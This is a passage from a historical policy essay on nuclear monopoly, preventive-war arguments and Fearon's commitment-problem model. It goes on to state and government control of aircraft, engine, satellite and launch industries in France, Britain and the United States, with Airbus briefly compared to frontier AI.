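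### The Soviet test and the American forecasts

American policy in these years depended on how long the monopoly would last. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 the CIA's analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated both dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

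Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were wrong mainly because they underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. Britain and the United States had bought up the rich ore outside the Soviet Union, Western governments restricted exports of equipment, and prewar surveys had found little good ore on Soviet territory. Analysts concluded that a uranium shortage would slow the Soviet program whatever it learned from spies or captured German scientists, but Soviet miners were already digging usable ore in the Urals.

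From early 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of highly purified calcium a month. The entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium that pure was making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make as many as 60 tons of metal. Analysts saw that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but set the evidence aside because they estimated that the Soviet Union had too little uranium ore for such a project.

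American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb were based on how long the American programme had taken, but the Soviet Union had advantages that the Manhattan Project had lacked. Its scientists knew that a bomb was possible, and they had both an official American account of the project, published in August 1945, and detailed designs from spies inside Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Even so, according to Holloway, it came twenty months later than the Soviet government's own target. Confidence in its own controls had helped lead the United States to misjudge Soviet progress, and the secrecy imposed by the 1946 act could not undo the wartime leaks.

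### The argument for striking first

Some Americans reasoned that if the monopoly was going to end, the country should use it while it lasted. This was an argument for preventive war, which means attacking a rival now because it is expected to be stronger later. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's files, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who argued that Stalin, like Hitler, was a dictator who should be stopped before he was ready.

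The idea of striking first also reached the White House in writing. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini and reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in December 1947. The board wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes" to what counts as aggression, so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The chiefs sent the report to Truman with these paragraphs bracketed for special attention. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, explained in a covering letter that the passages concerned a law making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation", meaning a first strike, to prevent an attack.

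General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, had argued in print that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to destroy America. When he recommended a preventive war in a 1950 interview, the head of the air force removed him. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in Boston that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech, and Matthews became ambassador to Ireland the next year.

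Historians disagree about how much support these men had. The strategist Bernard Brodie, who knew Anderson, described a very small but earnest minority. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars have realised. Gentile's documents suggest that planners considered the idea respectable, but that it had little influence on anyone who could order a war. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading a later doctrine of deterrence back into years when the planners were thinking mostly about how to win.

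American military planners were not at all sure that they could win a war with the Soviet Union. The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in the middle of 1948. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not defeat the country, and might unite its people. According to Holloway, the war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved that December assumed that the Red Army would overrun most of Western Europe and that the allies would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa.

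*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives more weight to a strong moral aversion to starting wars. The early 1950s are a better test of that claim because the military obstacles were shrinking. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps a hundred. President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum that year whether a duty to future generations might require war at the best moment, but his administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954. Moral aversion must have counted for something by then, and so must fear, since a single surviving Soviet bomber could have destroyed London. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war has thought dominance achievable or safe.

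### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two states should always be able to find a division of whatever they are disputing that leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why a preventive war can still break out, even between states that agree about their relative strength and understand each other's motives. The rising state has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it is stronger.

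Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow, and that the winner of a war keeps it from then on. One state is declining. It would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.3 tomorrow, and would lose 0.1 by fighting on either day. War today is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it. In peace, its rival can give it at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow the rival need offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2, and no offer today can prevent war. The rival would promise more for tomorrow, but it would have no reason to keep its word. If the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow were 0.5 instead, it could get 0.4 by fighting then, so peace would be worth up to 1.4 and could hold.

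Much depends on who sets tomorrow's terms. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks how much the rising state could credibly give up, which is everything beyond what it could secure by fighting. If a war would also cost the rising state 0.1, it could secure 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting tomorrow, so it could leave the declining state 0.4. Peace would then be worth up to 1.4 to the declining state, even in the first case.

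| Declining state's chance of winning tomorrow | Value of war today | Most that peace is worth if the rival sets tomorrow's terms | Most that peace is worth if the rival gives up all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

War is unavoidable on the first rule when tomorrow's chance is below 0.4, and on the more generous rule when it is below 0.2.

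Fearon's full model has infinitely many periods. The rising state's chance of winning a war goes from p₁ to p₂, a payoff one period later is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, and war costs the declining state c. The declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², so a large enough shift in power leads to war, and the shift needed is smaller if the declining state is more patient. Powell measures the cost of war as the fraction d of the prize that fighting destroys. Very patient states fight if the shift in the chance of winning, Δ, is large enough that Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1.

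This last result fits the mid-1950s well. The hydrogen bomb made war so destructive that, by Holloway's account, the leaders of every nuclear state came to regard it as unacceptable and knew that the others did too. The result is harder to reconcile with the late 1940s, when war would have been less destructive for Americans and a large shift in power was plainly coming. But an American victory was doubtful, and the shift was gradual. After its first test, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until December 28, 1949.

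In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack. Anderson and his colleagues mostly feared an attack, so the model captures only part of their case. It is more useful for understanding the Baruch Plan. Fearon's states fight because no third party can guarantee their agreements, and the plan's Atomic Development Authority would have been such a party. But the Soviet Union did not regard a body with an American-leaning majority as a third party.

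### The weapon, the secrecy and the ownership

The model does not include who owns the factories, so ownership could have contributed to the arms race only indirectly, by changing how fast power shifted or how much each side knew about the shift.

Stalin signed the order for a crash programme to build an atomic bomb on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and almost a year before the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The dates make it almost certain that he was reacting to the American weapon rather than to the act. He would have had the same reason to sign if DuPont had owned the plutonium works and sold its output to the army.

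American secrecy may have done more to make the Soviets distrustful. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, argued in September 1945 that nobody could keep the science secret for ever, and that negotiating with Moscow while holding the bomb "ostentatiously" in reserve would push the Soviets into building their own. They were already building one, though Stimson could still have been right that this approach would make them more suspicious. Holloway finds that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak, and that it left relations tenser than they would otherwise have been. Zaidi and Dafoe, who study the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), judge that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful role in attempts at international control.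 The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. Sharing more with Moscow might have built some trust, but it would also have helped the Soviets test a bomb sooner.

The American policy most clearly harmed the country's allies. Rules about information led to the break with Britain, the duplicated British research and the later exclusion of France. Congress could have written those rules without the government owning any plants.

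### What state control made possible

Critics of the monopoly have to account for the fact that no preventive war broke out between the nuclear powers, even though the United States alone had the bomb for four years and kept a large lead for another decade. Weaker states, however, have been attacked over their nuclear programs. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In those cases the attackers expected to lose little by fighting, which is when the commitment problem is most dangerous.

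Governments did eventually build a system of international control, on a smaller scale than Baruch had proposed. In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It owned no mines or large plants and came to rely mainly on inspection, which the Acheson-Lilienthal report had judged hopeless by itself. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes from this that a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

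The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA's inspectors a much larger job. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (2021), by Nuclear Policy 101, explains that in the 1940s and 1950s people saw the spread of weapons to new countries and the growth of existing arsenals as closely related problems. The treaty was much stricter about the first. Countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons and promised only to negotiate about disarmament. All other members agreed not to build any and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material in return for access to civilian technology. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together because neither wanted more nuclear powers, and the Soviets were particularly worried about West Germany. In 1963, President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine have it, including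 India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

State control of nuclear material helped make the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty workable. The IAEA deals with governments, and each member with nuclear material must keep a national system that accounts for it. A government that did not know who held the uranium in its country could hardly have signed, but it did not have to own the uranium. The United States had let private companies own nuclear fuel since 1964, and it could still sign because the companies needed licences and had to report what they held.

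## Nationalised aircraft and engine makers in France and Britain

Unlike the American atomic monopoly of 1946, aircraft manufacture can show what happens when a state takes over working companies with owners, customers and sought-after engineers. France and Britain took over aircraft or engine makers in 1936, 1944, 1971 and 1977, for different reasons each time, and state-owned companies from both countries later became partners in Airbus.

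### France, 1936: buying the factories and keeping the designers

The Popular Front, an alliance of left-wing parties, won the French election of May 1936 on a programme that included nationalising the arms industry. Veterans' associations regarded private arms makers as "merchants of death", and even centre-right politicians accepted nationalisation as long as it was limited to weapons. According to *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* (Chapman, 1990), the new air minister, Pierre Cot, had more practical reasons. Germany was rearming, while France bought its airframes (aircraft without their engines) from many small firms that overcharged the state. Earlier ministers had tried and failed to make these firms merge. Workers had also just occupied the aircraft factories in a wave of strikes, and Cot hoped that steadier orders would calm the industry.

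Parliament gave Cot until the end of March 1937 to complete the nationalisations, and 270 million francs instead of the 400 million he wanted. This was too little to buy the main engine makers, since the shares of the largest, Gnôme-et-Rhône, were worth 231 million francs alone. Cot took minority stakes in two of them, bought one minor engine firm, and concentrated on airframes. He regrouped about 80 percent of the airframe industry into five regional companies and added a sixth in 1937. The state held two-thirds of the shares in the original five and private investors held the rest, which reduced the cost to the state.

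The ministry had no engineers who could run the factories, so Cot had to keep the people who already did. The two leading designers, Henry Potez and Marcel Bloch, profited greatly from this. Potez received an estimated 65 million francs and Bloch 27.3 million for their factories, offices and landing fields, together about a third of Cot's budget. Each then ran a state company on a salary of 300,000 francs a year. They kept their design offices as private businesses, leased them to the companies they ran, and collected a fee on the aircraft that state factories built to their designs. Potez also insisted on immediate payment, and he was the only owner paid before the government devalued the franc that September. Some senators thought Cot had paid too much and gained too little control.

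Workers complained that their old bosses were still in charge, but many preferred the state as an employer. When Cot let employees of Latécoère, a private firm in Toulouse, transfer to the new state company there, 549 of the 807 did so.

Output fell at first, from 569 aircraft delivered to the air force in 1936 to 418 in 1937, and by the end of 1937 German factories were building six times as fast. Stocktaking and reorganisation had disrupted work, and more than half of the 1937 aircraft were bombers, which take longer to build. Chapman finds little evidence that the unions or the new forty-hour week, which conservatives blamed, did much harm before 1938. The main obstacle was a lack of money. The whole industry had 116 million francs for new plant and equipment in 1937, but by September 1939 the Air Ministry had handed out 2.3 billion. Monthly deliveries of warplanes rose from 41 in November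 1938 to 176 in May 1939.

State ownership helped turn the money into aircraft. In September 1938 the engineer Albert Caquot took charge of all the state companies and made their factories specialise. For the Morane 406 fighter, a factory in Toulouse made the tails, one near Paris the wings and one in La Rochelle the fuselages, and a fourth near Nantes assembled them. Caquot could not have given such orders to a dozen competing private firms. One private builder, Félix Amiot, was producing only about thirty aircraft a month in the summer of 1939, when even a state company that officials considered slow could build fifty or sixty. The ministry requisitioned Amiot's company that August. But Gnôme-et-Rhône, which remained mostly private, doubled its monthly output of engines between the end of 1938 and May 1940. Guy La Chambre, who succeeded Cot as minister, later testified that output "depended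 essentially on the director" and not on who owned the firm.

Large budgets arrived just as the reorganised French companies were ready to use them, so it is impossible to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of money in the French figures. The figures are evidence against the old charge that nationalisation wrecked French air power before the defeat of 1940, because the industry, though about two years too late, was growing very fast by then.

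### Britain, 1944: Power Jets

The designers left Power Jets, the small company behind the British jet engine. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, had patented a jet engine in 1930 and helped found the company in 1936. From July 1939 the government paid all its costs, which came to about £1.3 million by the end of 1943. Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, reports that this was more than sixty times what private investors had put in.

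Power Jets could design engines but not mass-produce them, so the Ministry of Aircraft Production gave the manufacturing to the car maker Rover. The two companies fought bitterly over who controlled the design. Rover's engineers secretly rearranged the engine so that air flowed straight through it, which made it easier to build. Whittle's colleagues saw this as an attempt to steal the engine and accused officials of collusion. In early 1943 Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet work and soon adopted the straight-through layout.

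The minister, Stafford Cripps, was a socialist who thought the public should own an invention whose development it had paid for. He told the House of Commons in April 1944 that he also wanted a permanent, government-owned research centre for the new engines (Hansard, 1944). Nahum takes this second motive seriously because Cripps had asked an outside expert how to set up such a centre some time before anyone proposed nationalising Power Jets. Whittle himself had urged Cripps in 1943 to nationalise the entire jet engine industry, on the grounds that no other company had risked its own money, but Cripps took over only Whittle's company, Power Jets.

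The two sides could not agree on a price, so Cripps issued an ultimatum. If the directors refused his terms, he would take back the factory Power Jets used, which the government owned, move the staff to a new state company by wartime order, and leave Power Jets with little but its patents. The directors accepted £135,500. Outside investors received just over three times what they had put in, after waiting up to eight years. Whittle had already given up his own financial interest.

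Lawyers for one shareholder protested that the sale came just as Whittle's genius had given the company "almost unlimited value". The timing was cruel, since the directors learned of the takeover on January 6, 1944, the day the government announced the jet engine to the public. When an MP said that many small shareholders thought the terms unfair, Cripps replied that the directors had negotiated them and that shareholders could vote (Hansard, 1944). But nobody could have named a fair market price, because the company's only real customer, the government, was also its landlord and its source of money, so the £135,500 mostly reflects the owners' weak bargaining position.

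Cripps gave the new state company the government's jet researchers, a distinguished board and a budget of about £600,000 for its first year. Whittle wanted it to develop complete engines and build a trial batch of each before handing the design to manufacturers. Rolls-Royce and de Havilland, which had built its own successful jet engine, threatened not to cooperate if the company worked this way. The government gave in, confined the company to research and in July 1946 turned it into an ordinary government laboratory, the National Gas Turbine Establishment.

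Whittle resigned in January 1946, and 16 of the company's specialist engineers had followed by April. The minister responsible, John Wilmot, told the Commons that private industry should make the engines because it could expand quickly in a war. The MP who had raised the matter suggested that the engineers did not want to be "bossed about by non-technical civil servants" (Hansard, 1946). Another four engineers and four draughtsmen soon resigned, according to *More Resignations*, a newspaper report from the same week.

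These departures are good evidence that a state can buy a laboratory and lose the people who made it valuable. But most of the engineers had worked for the state company for two years, and they left when the government stopped them from building engines and made them civil servants. Britain kept their skills because private firms hired them, and its jet industry did not stall. In October 1944 Rolls-Royce ran the Nene, then the most powerful jet engine in the world, only six months after starting work on it. If Cripps had also nationalised Rolls-Royce, as Whittle had wanted, the engineers would have had far fewer places to go.

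### Britain, 1971: Rolls-Royce and Lockheed

In 1971 a Conservative government nationalised Rolls-Royce, although it had come to power promising not to rescue failing firms. Three years earlier, Rolls-Royce had won a contract to supply engines for the TriStar, an airliner that the American company Lockheed was developing. Rolls-Royce offered its new RB211 for just under £200,000 an engine, while General Electric's price was £240,000 (Lazonick and Prencipe, *Sustained Innovation*, 2004). The contract included heavy penalties for late delivery.

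The RB211 was far larger than anything Rolls-Royce had made before. Its novel design had three rotating shafts, one inside another, which made it shorter and stiffer than rival engines with two. Its fan blades, also novel, were made of carbon fibre to save weight, but they failed a simulated bird strike. Going back to titanium added 300 pounds and required an expensive redesign. Meanwhile, Lockheed's aircraft grew heavier, and the thrust it needed from each engine rose by more than a fifth.

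The government had agreed at the start to pay about £47 million, or 70 percent of the expected launch costs, although its usual limit was 50 percent. By November 1970 the estimate had doubled to £135 million. The government then added £42 million and the banks £18 million, on condition that accountants re-examined the programme. According to Grace's Guide, an encyclopaedia of British industrial history, each engine would now cost more to make than Lockheed would pay for it. On February 4, 1971, Rolls-Royce went into receivership, which put its assets under the control of an outsider acting for its creditors.

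The government set up a new company to buy the engine business from the receiver, saying it wanted to protect national defence, joint projects with other countries, and the many air forces and airlines that relied on Rolls-Royce engines. Jobs were also at stake. In a debate a few days later, recorded in Hansard's *Rolls Royce Limited*, an MP quoted a newspaper estimate of 40,000 redundancies if the RB211 were cancelled, half of them at subcontractors. Because the state bought assets from a bankrupt firm, it did not have to offer shareholders a price. They were entitled only to what remained after the receiver had paid the creditors. The new company also did not have to honour the old contract, so the government could demand better terms from Lockheed.

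Lockheed was in a poor position to refuse, since it had designed the TriStar around this engine. It was also short of money, mainly because its C-5A military transport was costing twice the original estimate, according to *Rolls-Royce Crash* (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The British government would not pay to finish an engine for an aircraft that might never be built, so it insisted that the US government guarantee the bank loans Lockheed needed. Congress approved guarantees of up to $250 million in August 1971, by a single vote in the Senate. Lockheed agreed to pay more for each engine. It later repaid the loans, but it sold only 250 TriStars and stopped making airliners.

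Engineers came back to Rolls-Royce after the state took over. Stanley Hooker, one of its best-known designers, came out of retirement to fix the RB211 engine, with help from two colleagues over seventy. The government left daily management to the company but had to approve any investment above £25 million. Relations between the company's leaders and ministers were often bad. Kenneth Keith, the chairman from 1972, said he had taken the job on condition that junior ministers and officials did not interfere, and the Labour minister Tony Benn told him that a nationalised company had to answer for what it did.

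The taxpayer's return on Rolls-Royce is hard to calculate. The company reportedly received £425 million in state aid between 1971 and 1979. From 1979 to 1988 it received another £437 million towards launching engines, of which it repaid £118 million from sales. It lost £193 million in 1983 and cut its workforce from 62,000 to 41,000 between 1980 and 1984. In May 1987 Margaret Thatcher's government sold it on the stock market for £1.36 billion. That was more than the aid in cash terms, but prices in Britain had risen about fivefold since 1971, so the public may well have lost money.

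The government kept a golden share that let it veto a takeover, and it limited foreign ownership to 15 percent. After a challenge from the European Commission, it raised the limit in stages, reaching 49.5 percent in 1998. The golden share gave the government narrower power than the US government obtained over U.S. Steel in 2025.

The RB211 was a technical success. By 1990 Rolls-Royce had doubled its power without a fundamental redesign, and the company's share of the world market for civil engines had risen from 5 percent to 20 percent in the three years since privatisation. Supporters of state ownership and of privatisation can both claim that success, because Rolls-Royce developed the engine under state ownership and made most of its sales after privatisation. Lazonick and Prencipe give most of the credit to career engineers, who stuck with the three-shaft design throughout, though the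 same engineers had led the company into bankruptcy. The state paid for the engine after private lenders had given up on it. Because subsidy without ownership had already failed in 1970, Rolls-Royce offers fairly strong support for taking over a failing company, but much less evidence about taking over a successful one.

### Britain, 1977: British Aerospace and the price of a share

Britain's Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act of 1977 merged the British Aircraft Corporation, two companies from the Hawker Siddeley group and Scottish Aviation into a state company, British Aerospace. It also nationalised most of Britain's shipbuilders. The governing Labour Party argued that the public should own both industries because they depended largely on public orders and aid. The aircraft makers' owners were not bankrupt, so the government had to decide what to pay them.

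The act based compensation on the value of each company's shares between September 1, 1973, and February 28, 1974. If the shares had traded on the stock exchange, the government paid their average price over those six months. The aircraft makers belonged to larger groups and had no share price of their own, so valuers had to estimate what their shares would have sold for on the exchange. The government and a representative of the shareholders negotiated over this price, and a tribunal could settle it if they failed to agree. Owners received government bonds, with interest from the day of the takeover.

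Using old prices made sense because the period ended on the day of the election that brought Labour to power, before the prospect of nationalisation had done much to depress the shares. But the state did not take over the aircraft makers until April 29, 1977. Retail prices rose by about three-quarters in between, so an owner whose company had been worth £10 million would have needed about £17.5 million to be as well off. The act made no allowance for inflation or for any growth in the company's business after February 1974. Owners also complained that the formula used share values instead of assets and added nothing for control, although a buyer of a whole company normally pays extra for it.

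The government was also slow to pay, and finished assessing and paying compensation only at the end of 1981, according to Hansard (1984). In a related case, *Scotts' of Greenock (Est'd 1711) Ltd and Lithgows Limited*, the owners of a shipbuilder said that the £2.5 million they had received was less than its true value even at the valuation date set in the act.

Former owners took seven cases to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom*, they accepted the principle of nationalisation but called the compensation "grossly inadequate". The European Convention on Human Rights protects property but lets a state take it in the public interest, and they argued that it entitled them to the standard of compensation in international law. The court rejected all their complaints in July 1986. It replied that the international standard protects foreigners, who have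 no vote in the country that takes their property.

The court held that when a state takes property from its own citizens, compensation must bear a reasonable relation to the property's value but need not equal its full market value. A parliament that is reforming a whole industry may have good reasons to pay less. The court would overrule Parliament's judgement only if it plainly had no reasonable basis, and the court found a reasonable basis for using a single formula with a date chosen to avoid distortion. An American owner would have a much stronger claim because the US Constitution guarantees just compensation.

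Critics in the House of Lords were appalled by the ruling. Lord Harris of High Cross asked whether it contradicted the rule of "prompt, adequate and effective compensation", which British governments had long supported (Hansard, 1986). The terms did not hurt everyone equally. Another critic in the same debate admitted that people generally thought the payment for a shipbuilder in which he had a tiny interest was "not unreasonable". A formula based on old prices is hardest on owners whose companies have grown most since, so it would be especially harsh in a fast-growing industry. *Lithgow* settled what European states may lawfully pay without establishing that the owners had received what their companies were worth.

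British Aerospace provides little evidence about how state ownership affects output or engineers, because the state owned the whole company for only about four years, less time than a new airliner usually takes to develop. The company's most important move in that period was buying 20 percent of Airbus in 1979. The government sold just over half the shares in February 1981 and the rest in 1985, keeping a golden share.

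### Airbus

Airbus is the strongest evidence that governments can build a successful high-technology company. In 1969, when American firms dominated the world market, the French and West German governments agreed to develop its first airliner, the A300. The French partner, Aérospatiale, was a state company descended from those Cot set up in 1936. The governments lent much of the development money and recovered it through a charge on each aircraft sold, so they bore most of the loss if a model failed.

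The A300 entered service in 1974 and sold badly for several years. Private investors would probably have given up at that point. Airbus instead developed a range of aircraft, including the successful A320, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. By then Lockheed had stopped making airliners and Boeing had bought McDonnell Douglas, so without Airbus, airlines would have had only one large supplier in the West. In 2024 Airbus delivered 766 airliners and Boeing 348, although a strike and safety problems made that an unusually bad year for Boeing.

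Long-term public finance seems to have mattered more than public ownership. When the British government pulled out of the Airbus project in 1969, the private company Hawker Siddeley stayed in and designed the wings. Government money did not guarantee success. The British and French governments also paid for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, but only 14 ever carried paying passengers. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some European loans to Airbus were illegal subsidies, and that Boeing had received illegal subsidies too.

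R Street, a free-market think tank, concedes that Airbus produced competitive aircraft and challenged Boeing, but argues that Airbus is no model for frontier AI, which depends on speed, competition for talent and a tolerance for risk. Airbus's history supports the point about speed, since the company took about three decades to catch up with Boeing. It gives less support to the point about risk, because the governments kept paying for new models when the first was barely selling.

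R Street's main evidence against Airbus is the A380, a double-decker airliner that ran more than two years late and cost the parent company, EADS, an initial loss of $7 billion. R Street blames a structure that governments had imposed. The criticism has some merit, because the work was divided between France and Germany partly for political reasons. Designers in the two countries used different versions of the same software, and wiring from Hamburg did not fit when it reached Toulouse. But Boeing had no government shareholder, and its 787 was more than three years late, partly because the company had spread the work among suppliers around the world.

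The bargaining over jobs is better evidence of political interference. When Airbus needed to cut costs, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over how to divide the job losses between their countries, and the company's chief executive called such interference "a poison". The plan of February 2007 cut 4,300 jobs in France and 3,700 in Germany. Ownership cannot fully explain the bargaining, because the French state held about 15 percent of EADS but the German government held no shares when the crisis began in 2006. However, German voters worked in the factories, and Airbus still needed the German government's loans and orders.

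## American aerospace: private firms under government direction

Boeing and Lockheed, the American companies that Airbus set out to challenge, were always privately owned. The US government directed them, and most of American aviation and spaceflight, as a customer. It also paid for research, lent companies factories and decided which foreign buyers they could sell to. Rescues such as the 1971 loan guarantee for Lockheed were rare. Government direction left the companies' ownership and most of their competition in place, but the government could take away a market within weeks.

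### The patent pool of 1917

The Wright brothers' 1906 patent covered a way to balance an aeroplane in flight, and American courts read it broadly enough to apply to nearly every practical machine. In 1909 the brothers sued their main American competitor, Glenn Curtiss. By early 1917 the patent belonged to the Wright-Martin company, which wanted a 5 percent royalty, and Curtiss's company had patents of its own.

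On March 23, 1917, two weeks before the United States entered the First World War, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, proposed that aircraft makers pool their patents for a royalty of 1.25 percent. The makers resisted. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the committee overcame their resistance by promising large orders and threatening to take the patents by law. Wright-Martin and Curtiss gave in that June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars.

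The Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which ran the pool, began work on July 24 and soon handled nearly 200 patents. As *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* explains, the government could use all of them without negotiating over each one or fighting the owners in court. Critics immediately attacked the pool as a monopoly. The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit in 1965, and the pool closed ten years later.

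The patents may not have been the main obstacle to building an air force. Hush-Kit's *Those litigious men in their flying machines* (2020) also blames the Army's neglect of aviation and the trouble factories had copying European aircraft designed for craftsmen to build. Curtiss kept making aircraft throughout the lawsuit, and some economists deny that the patents blocked anyone. The episode is better evidence of the government's bargaining power, since a government about to become almost the only customer could set the price of a private invention without buying it.

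### The air mail crisis of 1934

In the early 1930s American airlines depended largely on payments for carrying mail. President Hoover's postmaster general, Walter Brown, wanted a few strong airlines with aircraft big enough for passengers. The Air Mail Act of 1930, which Brown drafted, let him pass over low bids and force companies to merge. He divided the routes in meetings with the large operators, and airlines controlled by three holding companies received 24 of the 27 contracts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco*.

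A Senate investigation turned these meetings into a scandal. On February 9, 1934, President Roosevelt cancelled every contract and told the Army to fly the mail. The Army had ten days to prepare, its pilots had little practice flying at night or on instruments, and the weather was terrible. Thirteen airmen died. Only five of them were on flights carrying mail, according to EUROAVIA's *The Air Mail Scandal* (2024), and the Air Corps had 54 accidental crash deaths that year, compared with 46 in 1933. But the public was furious. According to American Heritage, Roosevelt ordered the Army to end the fatal accidents or stop flying the mail, and the head of the Air Corps suspended all flights the next day. The airlines began taking back the routes in May.

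Ten days in midwinter was a fair test of whether this government could replace its contractors at short notice, but not of whether a government could run an air service.

The Air Mail Act of June 12, 1934, did more lasting damage to the companies than the cancellation had. It restored competitive bidding, barred the previous contractors and broke up the holding companies that combined airlines with aircraft factories. United Aircraft and Transport, the largest group in American aviation, owned Boeing, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and United Air Lines, and it split into three. It had promised to do so when it bid for new contracts, and it won back all but one of its old routes, Time reported. Its shareholders received shares in the three successors, so the government reorganised the group without taking any of its property. Other airlines got round the ban on previous contractors by changing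 their names, so that American Airways became American Airlines.

### Government-built factories in the Second World War

When rearmament began in the summer of 1940, officials assumed that private capital could pay for the new arms factories, according to the War Production Board's *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (1944). But aircraft makers were reluctant to build plants that would stand empty after the war, so in August the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for and owned factories and machines and leased them to companies to run. The rent was often a dollar a year for plants that worked only for the armed forces. This resembled the later arrangement at the government's nuclear plants, except that the companies already knew the business and designed many of the factories themselves.

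By the end of the war the corporation owned about 70 percent of the country's capacity to make aircraft and aircraft engines. American output rose from around 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 to about 96,000 in 1944. The United States spent its money on new capacity and left the companies in private ownership. France had also used public money and private designers, but it had bought existing factories first and found most of the money later.

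The government had trouble selling the factories. At a wartime Senate hearing reported by Time, the corporation's officials said they could not yet sell any of their roughly 1,000 plants, which had cost $6.8 billion, because the military might need them again. Many leases gave the company an option to buy at cost less depreciation, but after the war few companies wanted to pay that much for factories far too big for peacetime. By the autumn of 1947 the government had given its disposal agency industrial property valued at $4.6 billion, and the agency had sold about a third of it. The government kept a right to take back $350 million worth of the property. Buyers could get large discounts. US Steel, for example, paid $47.5 million for a steelworks in Utah that had cost about $200 million.

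Taxpayers bore most of that loss, but the aircraft companies' orders collapsed when Japan surrendered, and in 1946 the industry delivered fewer than 2,000 military aircraft. Some of the largest factories remained public property, including the one in Fort Worth, Texas, where Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter.

### COMSAT: a private company created by law

In July 1962 the telephone company AT&T paid NASA to launch Telstar, a communications satellite that AT&T had built with its own money. AT&T was ready to build a network of satellites. Several senators objected that taxpayers had paid for the rockets and should own the system. They filibustered the bill for a private system until the Senate voted to end debate, which it had not done since 1927.

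The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* set up the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, as a private, for-profit company under government regulation. The president appointed its first directors, with the Senate's consent, and later appointed three of the fifteen. Communications companies such as AT&T could own half the shares, and the public bought the other half in 1964 for $100 million. Private investors thus paid for the system, and AT&T did not control it.

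COMSAT represented the United States in INTELSAT, an international satellite organisation that grew from 19 member countries in 1964 to 109 in 1983. COMSAT's success is weak evidence about the merits of mixed ownership, because Congress had also protected it from American competitors. By the 1990s COMSAT benefited less from its privileges, and the restrictions on it had become a greater burden. A U.S. Senate report argued that the ownership rules limited COMSAT's access to capital, while its competitors could raise capital freely. Congress repealed the rules in 2000, and Lockheed Martin bought the company.

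### The Space Shuttle's monopoly and the rise of Ariane

In the launch market, by contrast, the government competed with its own suppliers. NASA planned for the Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, to replace every other large American rocket. The Shuttle could justify its cost only by flying often, so NASA needed almost the entire launch market. It required its own satellites to fly on the Shuttle, persuaded the Air Force to do the same, and attracted commercial customers with low prices. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put the cost of launching one common class of satellite at $15 million on the Shuttle, $25 million on the American Delta rocket and $30 million on Europe's Ariane.

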